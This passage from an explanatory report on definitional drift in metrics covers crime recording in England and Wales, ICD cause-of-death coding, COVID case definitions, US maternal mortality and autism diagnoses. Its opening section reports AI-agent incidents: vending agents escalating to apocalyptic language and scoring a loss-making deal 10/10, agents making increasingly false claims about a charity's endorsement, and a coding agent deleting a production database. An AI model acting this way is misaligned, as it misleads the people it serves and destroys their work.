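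These were early-2025 models with five runs each, so the traces show what can happen but not how often it happens with current agents. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Telling drift from a mistaken belief therefore requires a record of what the agent believed and how it labelled events at each step.

### Incidents in real systems

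Public accounts of incidents in 2025 and 2026 show parts of the loop, but none clearly shows a drifting definition causing ever stronger action. *Safety Report August 2025* has the closest example of escalating language. It comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, which also put agents in charge of seven real vending machines. Customers wanted refunds, but Andon's staff, who handled them by hand, did not respond for some time. The agent acting as chief executive, based on Claude Sonnet 4, began to describe the delay as a nuclear apocalypse and created many meaningless notes and tasks.

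Andon Labs reports that such language seems to grow over time as models interact with themselves and each other. In extreme cases, it reports, agents stop using their tools efficiently. This might involve definitional drift, if the same delay would have seemed minor to the agent a week earlier. Nobody appears to have tested this by having the agent rate an old event again. The company saw no agent take power-seeking actions to match its language.

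Another of the company's agents declared success too early. A customer had asked it to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message. When a customer offered $1,000 for $50,000 of store credit, the agent accepted and gave the deal 10 out of 10 on both. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, though much of it was on paper, since all seven machines together had sold only about $14,000 of goods. When asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent sought guidance, and it later cancelled orders. The scores may never have measured profit, so they hadn't necessarily drifted.

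AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a similar factual error by a group of agents promoting a tool by email. Over dozens of messages, the agents made larger and larger claims, until they said that a charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. One agent recorded in its own notes that the charity had rejected the tool.

An anecdote from the AI company TinyFish comes closer to showing the full loop. In it, an AI system at a drinks manufacturer failed to recognise the company's products in holiday packaging, misread the data and increased production until warehouses filled with hundreds of thousands of excess cans. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the manufacturer. If it is accurate, this was not definitional drift, because the packaging changed while the recognition rule stayed the same.

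A destructive action can also come from a plain mistake. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an agent that misinterpreted a routine task and destroyed a company's data. The agent did not respond to a trend or escalate as a gap persisted.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) predicts a more serious case. He expects companies to let AI agents repair their software without human approval. Eventually, he argues, agents will face a fault they can't fix and make it worse with each attempt, leaving people to fight the agents as well as the fault.

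Conventional automation has already failed in a somewhat similar way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. One Amazon service spreads internet traffic across many machines and uses an automatic health check to remove any that seem to have failed. New machines were entering service before their network settings were complete, so some healthy machines failed the check. The service removed them, then restored them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered a broader automatic response that removed more capacity, leaving some applications with too few machines to handle their traffic.

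AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but the connection errors ended only after engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36. A faulty measurement caused the loop; the standard for a healthy machine hadn't changed. AWS said it would limit how much capacity the system can remove when health checks fail. That limit would also work if the definition of a healthy machine drifted.

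## Crime figures that moved because recording rules moved

Police forces publish counts of recorded crimes and face pressure to act when the counts rise. The recording rules change from time to time, so crime statistics contain some of the best-documented examples of definitional drift. England and Wales are especially informative because a large survey of victims has run alongside the police figures since 1981.

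### From an event to a recorded crime

An event has to pass through several steps before it appears in police figures. Somebody reports it, or an officer comes across it. The police then decide whether to record it as a crime, which category it belongs to and how many crimes it amounts to. For crimes that the public reports, the total is roughly

recorded crimes = incidents × share reported × share recorded × crimes counted per incident

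A change in any of these factors moves the total in proportion, and a change in classification moves crimes from one category to another.

According to *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) bulletin for the year to March 2026, victims reported only about 36% of survey incidents to the police, excluding fraud and computer misuse. If that share rose to 40%, recorded crime would rise by about 11% with no increase in actual crime. Police are now urging shops to report every theft, and ONS thinks this probably explains part of the recent growth in recorded shoplifting.

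A crime's classification can depend on small details. Under the Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025), pulling a bag cleanly from someone's shoulder is theft from the person, but it is robbery if the victim resists and the thief has to overcome that resistance.

In May 2023, the Home Office stopped requiring police to record two crimes when a victim reported stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour together with another offence by the same person. In the year to March 2025, recorded malicious communications, which often accompany such behaviour, fell by 42%, while ONS reported small rises in stalking and harassment. Even homicide figures depend on when police record a death as a homicide. The 96 victims of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster entered the homicide series in April 2016.

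### Why a victim survey can check police records

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit a sample of households and ask people aged 16 and over which crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months. People can mention a crime whether or not they told the police, so changes in reporting to the police or in police recording don't affect the result. ONS says the survey's methods have remained comparable since 1981. The survey is therefore close to a fixed scoring rule, even when police recording rules change.

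The survey leaves out crimes against businesses, homicides, and people living in places such as care homes and student halls, so it can't be used to check figures for them. It also measures rare crimes poorly, because few people in the sample have experienced them. ONS (2025) estimated that there were 65,000 robberies in the year to June 2025, down 53% from 139,000 a year earlier, but warned that such estimates are volatile. ONS prefers police data for robbery, homicide and weapons offences.

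Hospital data can provide a check on police figures where the survey can't. In the year to March 2026, recorded knife crime fell by 8% and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 5%. Hospital staff don't apply police recording rules, so the agreement is good evidence of a real fall.

### The 2014 audit and the rise in recorded violence

In January 2014 the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) withdrew its accreditation of police recorded crime, after an assessment found that the underlying data might be unreliable. The figures are still official statistics, but they no longer carry the quality mark that the survey has.

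The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, examined all 43 forces between February and August that year. Inspectors checked more than 8,000 reports of crime, and HMIC's *Crime-recording* found that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes they should have recorded. For violent crimes the figure was 33%.

At these percentages, better recording alone could create a large false trend. If police had recorded only 81% of reported crimes and then began to record them all, the total would rise by 23% (1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23). Recorded violence would rise by 49%, enough to hide a real fall of up to a third.

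Police-recorded violence rose sharply after 2015, and ONS attributes this mainly to better recording. But two sources that don't depend on police recording show similar falls in violence overall. The survey's estimate of violent incidents fell 33%, from about 1.5 million in the year to March 2016 to 989,000 in the year to March 2026. The estimated number of people treated in emergency units for injuries from violence was 31% lower in 2024 than in 2014. The survey's face-to-face interviews undercount domestic violence, since victims may not disclose it to an interviewer, so the survey could miss part of a rise in it.

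Recording failures of the size found in 2014 can't explain the whole rise in recorded crime. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, recorded crime rose about 44%, from 3.6 million offences in the year to March 2015 to 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. Adjusting the earlier figure for the missing 19% raises it to about 4.4 million, which still leaves a 17% rise. More reporting by victims, new offences and changes in police activity could all have contributed. An analyst who corrected only for the audit would therefore still see a rise in crime that the survey doesn't show.

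The inspectorate now audits each force roughly every three to five years. According to OSR, inspectors sample incidents where they expect to find a crime and check whether the police recorded one. Repeated audits can track the share of reported crimes that police record, which is one factor in the formula, but they can't detect a change in how many victims go to the police.

Recorded violence would have been an especially misleading success metric in these years. A force that fixed its records would have seemed to be failing, and would have looked worse than one that still left a third of its violent crimes unrecorded.

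### Robbery in the year to March 2026

In the year to March 2026, recorded robbery of personal property fell by 9%, to 57,693 offences, while total robbery rose by 10%, to 87,362. The total rose because robbery of business property increased by 91%, to 29,669.

In April 2025 the Home Office issued what it presented as a clarification of how police should record violent thefts from shops. If a thief uses or threatens violence against anyone in the shop, either while stealing or to get away with the goods, police should record a robbery. According to the trade magazine Convenience Store, police previously recorded such a case as a shop theft and a separate assault. The clarification changed how officers applied the recording rule, but not the legal offence of robbery.

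ONS says in its main points that total robbery rose "mainly because of" better recording of business robbery, but in its section on robbery it says only that the clarification "has contributed to" the increase. It doesn't estimate how many of the extra robberies police would previously have recorded as something else.

Successive ONS bulletins allow a rough estimate. Each gives a total for the latest 12 months, so each new total drops one quarter and adds the same quarter a year later. The difference between consecutive totals shows how far the new quarter exceeded the one it replaced.

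| Year ending | Business robberies | Change on previous year | Newest quarter minus same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15,520 | +50% | – |
| June 2025 | 18,534 | +55% | about 3,000 |
| September 2025 | 22,478 | +66% | about 3,900 |
| December 2025 | 26,158 | +78% | about 3,700 |
| March 2026 | 29,669 | +91% | about 3,500 |
| June 2026 | 31,089 | +67% | about 1,400 |

Business robbery had already grown by 50% in the year before the clarification, or by about 1,300 offences a quarter. Over the next four quarters, when figures recorded under the clarified rule were compared with figures recorded under the old practice, the average increase was about 3,500. In April to June 2026, when both figures in the comparison followed the clarified rule, the increase fell to about 1,400. A one-off change in recording on top of steady growth would produce this pattern.

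If business robbery had grown by about 5,200 offences, as it did the previous year, it would have reached 20,700. The clarification would then account for the other 9,000 offences, nearly two thirds of the annual rise in business robbery. Without the clarification, total robbery would have been almost flat.

The result depends on how much business robbery is assumed to have grown. If business robbery had stayed level, the clarification would account for the whole increase of about 14,100, and total robbery would have fallen by about 7%. If business robbery had grown by another 50%, the clarification would account for only about 6,400, and total robbery would have risen by about 3%. So the available figures don't show whether total robbery would have risen or fallen under the old practice.

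Even the steady-growth estimate has weaknesses. Some of the growth before April 2025 may have come from changes in reporting or recording. Forces may also have adopted the clarified rule gradually, in which case part of the latest quarter's increase still comes from the change in recording. ONS revises its figures slightly between bulletins.

The victim survey can't resolve the question, because it excludes crimes against businesses. Classifying a sample of violent shop thefts from before April 2025 under both practices (dual coding) would give a much firmer answer. Personal robbery is easier to interpret. The clarification concerned thefts from shops, so it gives no obvious reason to doubt the 9% fall in personal robbery, which had already fallen by 10% in the year to March 2025.

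The clarification may also have made shoplifting seem to fall faster than it did. Recorded shoplifting fell by 4%, from 530,324 offences to 507,086. ONS says the clarification probably had a small effect on that total, but the effect may still be a substantial share of the fall of about 23,000. If police would otherwise have recorded all the extra robberies as shoplifting, the three estimates above would account for about a quarter to three fifths of the fall. The Slough Express (2026) reports that recorded shoplifting in East Berkshire fell by almost 22%, partly because police had begun to classify more cases as robbery.

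The robbery sections of ONS's bulletins for the years to June and September 2025 reported the increases of 55% and 66% without mentioning the clarification. ONS mentioned it in the next bulletin, in April 2026, a year after the change. Anyone who had used the earlier bulletins to judge whether shops needed more protection could easily have thought the whole increase was real. The newer bulletin, for the year to June 2026, still shows total robbery up by 10% and personal robbery down by 7%, because the clarified rule covered only the last quarter of the year used for comparison. The first comparison between two full years under the clarified rule will be for the year to March 2027.

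### The FBI's new definition of rape

In the United States, the FBI made a much larger change openly and published an estimate of its effect. Since the 1920s, its national statistics had defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". That definition excluded male victims and many assaults in which the attacker used no force, such as those on people too drunk to consent. A new definition, which took effect in 2013, covers any penetration of the vagina or anus with a body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, without the victim's consent. It includes victims of either sex and doesn't require force.

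The FBI estimated that the new definition of rape would count up to 41.7% more offences than the old one, a comparability ratio of 1.417. At that ratio, a police agency that switched definitions would report more rapes than the year before unless the real number had fallen by more than 29% (1 − 1/1.417). Figures for the first half of 2013 reportedly rose under the new definition and fell under the old one.

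Those two results don't necessarily conflict. If the rise came from comparing 2013 cases under the new definition with 2012 cases under the old one, the switch caused most or all of it, unless the rise was well above 40%. The fall is the better guide to the trend in offences the old definition covered, but it doesn't measure rapes of men or other cases that definition left out, which could have been rising. Agencies also switched at different times, so the two figures may cover different places.

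A single national ratio is only a rough correction for any one agency. For example, the count would rise more at an agency that receives many reports from male victims than at one that receives few. The new definition is still closer to what most people mean by rape, and the FBI had good reason to accept a break in the series.

### When the survey's own questions changed

A victim survey is a useful check only while its own method stays the same. In the year to March 2026, the share of people in England and Wales who said they had experienced or witnessed anti-social behaviour in their area rose from 35.5% to 40.9%. The wording of these questions has not changed since 2012, but in April 2025 ONS removed some questions from earlier in the survey to make room for others, which changed what some people were asked just before the anti-social behaviour questions.

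ONS could estimate the effect because it randomly assigns each person in the survey to one of four routes, which share many questions but differ in others. The April 2025 changes removed questions about household security from Route B and about vehicle security from Route C, but left this part of Routes A and D almost unchanged. Because the assignment is random, a real increase in anti-social behaviour should appear about equally in all four routes, while an effect of the missing questions should appear only in B and C.

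In a methodology article published in August 2026, ONS reported that the share rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in Routes A and D and by 6 to 7 points in Routes B and C. Without Routes B and C, the overall rise was 4.4 points instead of 5.4, so ONS judged that 4.4 points, or about four fifths of the rise, were genuine. The missing questions seem to have added roughly 2 points in Routes B and C, which hold about half the sample, and therefore about 1 point to the national figure.

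ONS also fitted a model to the monthly figures to test for a jump in April 2025 beyond the existing trend. It found one with an odds ratio of 1.18, meaning that the odds of a person reporting anti-social behaviour were 18% higher after the change. That would raise a starting share of 35.5% to about 39.4%, which is most of the total increase, so the model taken alone could suggest that the questionnaire was the main cause.

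The comparison between routes is more convincing, because a model of one series can't separate the effect of a new questionnaire from a real increase that began in the same month. Only Routes B and C showed a significant jump when each route was modelled separately. Route A rose gradually after April, which supports the view that some of the increase was real. The estimate of 4.4 points is still somewhat uncertain, because it comes from only half the sample and assumes that the small changes to Routes A and D had no effect.

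ONS suggests that questions about locks and car alarms may have influenced what people had in mind when they reached those on anti-social behaviour. Removing the security questions also moved the anti-social behaviour questions closer to ones about the police. Either change could affect the answers even though the wording stayed the same, much as a language model's verdict can depend on what else is in its prompt. A change in question order in April 2018 had only a small effect, so there was little reason to expect a larger one this time.

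Police records couldn't resolve the question. Police recorded about 1 million anti-social behaviour incidents, as before, but inspectors had found that many forces needed to improve how they identified and recorded them. ONS decided to keep using the full sample, so the published figure remains 40.9%, though ONS estimates that a figure comparable with the previous year's would be about 39.9%. ONS is now reviewing how it develops the questionnaire and says in *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) that it is looking for better ways to monitor the effects of such changes.

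The mix of people who answer could change too. About 48% of those selected took part in the year to March 2026, compared with 64% before the pandemic. ONS checks every quarter that the sample still resembles the population, but these checks can't fully rule out that people who take part have different experiences of crime from those who refuse.

The government uses the survey's estimate of domestic abuse as a success metric. That estimate rose from 7.8% of people to 9.6% in the year to March 2026. ONS believes that some of the increase is real but that changes to the questionnaire and how it was implemented probably affected the size of the increase. It hasn't separated the two effects.

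The government tracks its aim of halving violence against women and girls within a decade using a combined measure of domestic abuse, sexual victimisation and stalking. The published figure for women was 12.8% in both years. ONS introduced new questions on sexual victimisation and stalking in between and says the two figures are not comparable, so the unchanged figure does not show a lack of progress.

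## Disease and death figures that moved because classifications moved

Death certificates stay on file, so statisticians can reclassify the same deaths whenever the rules change. Mortality statistics is therefore one of the few fields where anyone has measured definitional drift directly.

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of disease categories, with rules for choosing one underlying cause when a doctor has written several on a death certificate. For deaths from 1999 onwards, the United States replaced the ninth revision (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10), which had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and some different selection rules. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by dual coding. They took deaths already coded under ICD-9, from 1996, and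 coded them again under ICD-10. Their preliminary report covers about 1.85 million certificates, or 80% of that year's deaths.

### One set of deaths under two sets of rules

For each cause of death, Anderson and colleagues divided the ICD-10 count by the ICD-9 count to get a comparability ratio.

| Cause | Ratio | Standard error | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 0.0071 | ICD-10 includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 put elsewhere |
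| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | 0.0042 | It now takes precedence over pneumonia, and septic shock moved into the category |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | 0.0002 | Small movements in both directions |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 0.0002 | Coders ignore "cardiac arrest" if the certificate names a more specific cause |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.0018 | Pneumonia counts as a consequence of many more conditions |

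The final ratios differ slightly. In *Comparability ratio*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now gives 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia.

The standard error measures how precisely the sample estimates the ratio. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which for septicemia runs from 1.187 to 1.203. The errors are small because the same deaths appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so most of the chance variation cancels. For heart disease, dividing one year's deaths by another year's would give a standard error of about 0.0018, roughly nine times as large as with dual coding. Ratios for rare causes are less certain even with dual coding. Syphilis deaths fell from 33 to 21 when recoded, and the interval for that ratio runs from 0.40 to 0.87.

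A standard error doesn't measure bias in the sample. The coding software rejected more than 450,000 certificates, and coders had classified only 13,703 of those by hand by the time the report came out. Anderson and colleagues left out ratios for causes of death that the sample clearly represented poorly, such as maternal deaths.

Deaths can also change category when the ratio is 1, because the ratio measures only the net effect. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both revisions, but the ratio's standard error of 0.0022 implies that roughly 440 deaths changed category, about half in each direction.

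Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, but almost all of that drop came from the new classification rules. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio, which adjusts for the rule change, gives 64,144, and the drop shrinks to 0.7%.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* shows the opposite error. The state recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an apparent rise of 19%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the comparability ratio of 1.1949 gives 379, and the rise disappears.

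The department puts an interval of 375.3 to 382.7 around the adjusted count and notes that 376 falls inside it. The conclusion is right, but the interval supports it poorly. The calculation applies the ratio twice. Applying it once gives about 376.2 to 381.4, which just excludes 376. Both intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the ratio. They omit chance variation in the number of deaths, which gives the difference between the two years a standard error of about 29, so a gap of 3 is no evidence of change.

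### Why a ratio goes out of date

Alzheimer's deaths in Wisconsin rose from 513 to 1,169 in the same year. Applying the ratio raises the 513 to 797, which still leaves a 47% increase. Some of that increase is probably definitional too, because the ratio is based on deaths in 1996 and the mix of diagnoses had since changed.

ICD-10 moved nearly all deaths from "presenile dementia" into the Alzheimer's category. Between 1996 and 1998, when ICD-9 was still in use, national deaths from presenile dementia rose by 32%, while Alzheimer's deaths rose by only 6%. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 if based on 1998 deaths, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 if based on 1999 deaths. With a ratio of 1.9, Wisconsin's 513 deaths would become 975, leaving a rise of 20%. That remaining rise could reflect a real increase, doctors naming the disease more often, or a difference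 between Wisconsin and the country as a whole.

A ratio can also be based on a rule that was never used. ICD-10 originally counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that the vehicle had a motor, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials then decided to count any vehicle accident on a road, and the ratio became 0.9754. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services used the older ratio, which turned 753 deaths in 1998 into 642. Deaths then appeared to have risen 19% to 761 in 1999, an increase the new classification seemed to have masked. The revised ratio gives a rise of about 4%. The state's 1999 data seem to follow the revised rule, because the category that would otherwise have received these deaths grew only from 9 to 32.

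The department's *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* rightly warns that a coding change can hide real changes. The motor vehicle figures show that a badly matched correction can also make changes appear that never happened.

### When nobody coded the cases twice

Dual coding is expensive, and many countries have never done it. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* (van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues, 2014) describes the alternatives. The French demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé match categories in the old and new classifications by their medical content, then compare the counts before and after the change to work out how deaths moved between categories. This takes a great deal of expert labour. Other researchers look for sudden jumps in each cause's time series, by eye or with software.

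Van der Stegen and colleagues refined the second approach for the Netherlands, Canada and Italy. They model each cause's share of all deaths as

share = trend + b × δ + noise

where δ is 0 before the new classification and 1 after it, and b is the jump. The estimated comparability ratio is (trend + b) ÷ trend. For respiratory diseases in Canada, the jump was a loss of 2.15 percentage points from a share of roughly 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.78.

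The main improvement is to require the jumps for all causes to add up to zero, because reclassifying deaths can't change how many people died. Without this requirement, the correction would have added 516 deaths to the Dutch total. The same constraint would suit an AI system that puts every case into exactly one category.

Canada and Italy had also done dual coding, so the researchers could compare the two methods. The estimated ratios mostly differed from 1 in the same direction, but the time-series ratios were further from 1 than the dual-coding ratios in 12 of 16 groups of causes in Canada and in 11 groups in Italy. In three groups in each country the directions differed, though the ratios were close to 1.

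Van der Stegen and colleagues treat the broad agreement as validation, which is generous because a correction with the right sign but the wrong size can still leave a false trend. They also point out that their corrected series run more smoothly across the break than the dual-coded ones, but their model assumes a smooth trend and would produce a smooth result whether or not the correction was right. Dual coding is also an imperfect standard, because both countries left out some certificates, probably those that were hardest to code.

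Like ONS's model of anti-social behaviour, the method can't separate the effect of a new rule from a real change that begins at the same time, so it would wrongly remove the effect of a new treatment introduced that year. It also needs long series on both sides of the break, and Italy had only three usable years afterwards. A rule that changes gradually is even harder to detect, because it produces no jump and looks like part of the trend.

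The United States suspended work on adopting ICD-11 because of its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026). The delay will keep US series consistent for longer but make them harder to compare with those of countries that switch.

### Seven definitions of COVID-19 in seven weeks

During China's first COVID-19 wave, the National Health Commission issued seven versions of its case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The early versions were narrow, but later ones allowed doctors to count milder cases and people with no known link to Wuhan or to another patient.

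*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve and transmission parameters in mainland China* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of infections counted as cases rose 7.1-fold from version 1 of the case definition to version 2, 2.8-fold from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2-fold from version 4 to version 5. China had reported 55,508 confirmed cases by 20 February. The paper estimates that the total would have been 232,000 (95% credible interval 161,000 to 359,000) if doctors had used version 5 throughout and had enough tests.

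Broader definitions also make an epidemic seem to spread faster. If the share of infections detected grows by a factor k over T days, then

apparent daily growth rate = real growth rate + ln(k) ÷ T

If a 2.8-fold increase in detection takes ten days to appear fully in the figures, it adds about 0.10 to the daily growth rate, so an epidemic with a constant number of new infections would seem to double about once a week. Tsang and colleagues therefore estimated the growth rate together with the jumps in detection, and they warn that ignoring the changing definitions will bias growth rates and doubling times.

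Their estimates depend on a simple model in which infections grow and then decline exponentially. Nobody applied the successive definitions to the same patients. The definitions also changed while testing was expanding and China was locking down Wuhan, so the estimated jumps may include some of those effects. Antibody surveys can show roughly how many people caught the virus, but not how quickly it spread from week to week.

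Hubei province reported 14,840 new COVID-19 cases for 12 February 2020. Doctors had diagnosed 13,332 of these without a positive test, a category the province had just begun to include. Because officials reported that category separately, readers could easily subtract it to get 1,508 new cases under the old definition.

### A checkbox and the maternal death rate

The United States counts a maternal death when a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end from a cause related to the pregnancy. According to ProPublica, death certificates used to miss many of these deaths, possibly up to half. From 2003, states gradually adopted a new certificate with a checkbox for whether a woman had been pregnant at death or in the previous year. Reported maternal death rates often doubled in states that added the checkbox.

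The checkbox picked up maternal deaths that doctors had missed, but it also added false ones. In 2013, certificates recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as recently pregnant. When CDC compared a sample of checkbox deaths from 2014 and 2016 with hospital records, more than half were potentially false positives. Because maternal deaths are rare, even a few false positives can change the rate substantially.

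CDC published no official national maternal mortality rate between 2007 and 2018. The rate rose from 12.7 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2007 to 17.4 in 2018, which CDC attributed largely to changes in data collection. From 2018, CDC stopped using the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates for women aged 45 or over.

K. S. Joseph and colleagues argued in 2024 that this didn't go far enough. They counted a death as maternal only if the certificate mentioned pregnancy among the causes of death. Between 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, the rate rose from about 9.7 to 23.6 under CDC's method, but only from 10.2 to 10.4 under theirs. If their rule is a fair fixed standard, nearly all of the increase was definitional. The publisher's press release, *Good News* (2024), mentions that maternal deaths among women with cancer had risen 46-fold, another sign of misclassification.

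CDC told NPR (2024) that Joseph's method was known to produce "a substantial undercount". For example, if a pregnant woman dies of high blood pressure and the doctor writes only "hypertension", the method does not count a death that the checkbox would identify. CDC also objected, in Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC responds to maternal death rate study, refutes claims*, that the study did not show the size of any overcount. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists conceded that the checkbox had flaws but said it had addressed a real problem.

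Joseph agreed that the method probably undercounts, but called it the best available for judging the trend. That defence is sound if the method misses the same share of deaths in both periods, but that share may have changed. A doctor who has ticked a box for pregnancy might see less need to mention pregnancy again among the causes. The method would then miss a larger share of deaths now than in 1999 and could hide part of a real rise.

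The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. The press release reports that CDC's own statisticians had attributed the entire rise from 2003 to 2017 to the checkbox. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (2024) recounts that the statisticians also criticised a separate study for ignoring the checkbox. The two sides still disagree, mainly about the true level of maternal mortality and what happened after 2018.

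*Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* attributes less of the earlier rise to the checkbox. It compared states over time and linked 31.1% of the attributable increase to the new certificate and 31.0% to obesity. But obesity was rising while states were adopting the checkbox, so a regression may not separate the two effects well. *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023* uses a better test, based on the states' different adoption dates. A real national increase should appear in all states at about the same time, while a checkbox effect should appear in each state when it changes its certificate.

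The best check on the official rate is a second CDC system, in which clinically trained epidemiologists review each death using the certificate and other available records. They count pregnancy-related deaths up to a year after pregnancy. *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States* (Njie, Hollier and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in this second rate between 2005 and 2018, which supports the view that the earlier rise in the official figures was mostly an artefact. The review starts from the same certificates, so it isn't fully independent of the checkbox, but reviewers can reject a wrongly ticked box.

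After 2018 the rates from the two systems rose and fell together. The official rate rose by 89%, to 32.9 in 2021, and then fell by 46%, to 17.9 in 2024. The trend that Njie and colleagues fitted to the reviewed deaths rose by about 73% and then fell by about 45%. This is good evidence that the rise and fall during the pandemic years were real. A weakness of the four-year averages that Joseph and colleagues compared is that the 2018–2021 average hides the peak.

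COVID-19 explains much of the rise, though the share depends on the starting year. A government report cited by ProPublica associates a quarter of maternal deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 520, with the disease. That equals about 70% of the two years' combined increase in official deaths over the 2018 level, but over 90% of the increase over the 2019 level. The increase from 2018 to 2019, before the pandemic, remains unexplained.

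The true rate is also uncertain. Both systems gave a rate of about 33 in 2021, but the reviewed rate includes deaths up to a year after pregnancy, and about 30% of those usually occur after the first 42 days. Without them, the reviewed rate would be about 23, so the official rate was roughly 40% higher on a comparable basis. *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* puts the usual gap at more than 50%.

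A stable total can also hide a real problem. Njie and colleagues found that deaths from haemorrhage rose by about 7% a year from 2017 to 2024, while Joseph and colleagues reported a long-run fall in deaths from direct obstetric causes, including haemorrhage after birth. The studies cover different periods and use different rules, so both could be right. A health service that dismissed every reported increase as a checkbox effect could miss the recent rise in haemorrhage deaths.

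### How much of the rise in autism is real

Real change is harder to separate from changes in definition for autism, because no laboratory test defines it and doctors' idea of it has broadened over decades. Danish evidence is unusually good because national registers record diagnoses for the whole population. *Unveiling autism spectrum disorder in South East Asia* cites a Danish study in which new diagnoses rose from 9.0 per 100,000 person-years in 1995 to 38.6 in 2010.

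Danish psychiatrists adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and in 1995 the country's registers began to include outpatients as well as people admitted to hospital. Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed 677,915 children born between 1980 and 1991. Because children born in different years were at different ages when the changes took effect, the researchers could estimate how much each change raised the chance of an autism diagnosis.

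| Change in reporting | Share of the rise explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnostic criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
| Outpatient records alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both together | 60% | 33–87% |

The separate shares add up to more than 60% because the effects overlap. About 40% of the rise remains unexplained, with an interval of 13% to 67%. That remainder isn't necessarily a real increase, since parents and doctors may also have become more aware of autism in ways that don't correspond to any dated change in the records.

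*Neonatal Jaundice and Autism*, which argues for a biological cause, calls this evidence weak. It suggests that new criteria could be a response to a real change in the condition, but this doesn't apply to the outpatient records, because adding existing patients to a register is purely administrative. It also suggests, fairly, that the study cannot exclude an increase in milder cases.

A Swedish twin study by Lundström and colleagues came closer to using a fixed scoring rule. Among children born from 1993 to 2002, registered autism diagnoses rose, but the share whose parents reported autism symptoms in a standard telephone interview stayed level. *Neonatal Jaundice and Autism* objects that parents' memories may not be comparable if some were interviewed longer after the events than others. The twin study limits that problem because it interviewed parents when their children were 9 or 12.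 Parents may still describe the same behaviour differently as awareness grows, but that would more likely create a rise than hide one.

A trend in autism diagnoses can come entirely from changes in definition even if every new diagnosis is correct, so checking only the diagnosed children can't show whether autism became more common. *Rate of first recorded diagnosis of autism and other pervasive developmental disorders* reviewed British records from 1988 to 2001 and found that over 90% of the diagnoses were probably correct, but the researchers couldn't tell how many children earlier doctors had missed.

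The US CDC reported in April 2025 that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in its monitoring areas had autism in 2022, up from 1 in 36 in 2020. The monitoring system looks for an autism diagnosis, diagnostic code or special-education classification in children's records, so any change in who gets assessed affects the figure. CDC had also changed its case definition with the 2018 data. The 2022 rates ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 children in one part of Texas to 53.1 in the California area. This fivefold difference probably reflects local screening and services more than biology.

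Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, called the rise in autism diagnoses an epidemic, rejected better diagnosis as the explanation and promised to identify environmental causes. In September 2025 the administration advised pregnant women to limit their use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the Food and Drug Administration began to change the drug's label. Whether a drug affects autism is a separate question from why the count has risen. If much of the rise comes from changes in definition, it is weak evidence for any particular cause.

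Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in autism diagnoses reflects a real increase. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* attributes most of the rise to broader categories, less stigma, incentives to diagnose and better detection among groups such as women and adults, but acknowledges that drift in diagnosis is hard to demonstrate directly. *From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation* gives more weight to a possible increase in underlying risk. The Danish estimate of 60% can't simply be applied to the United States, because the records, services and dates of the changes differ. A firmer answer would require assessors to apply one set of criteria to comparable descriptions of children from different decades, without knowing when each child was born.

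## Testing whether a scale kept its meaning: measurement invariance

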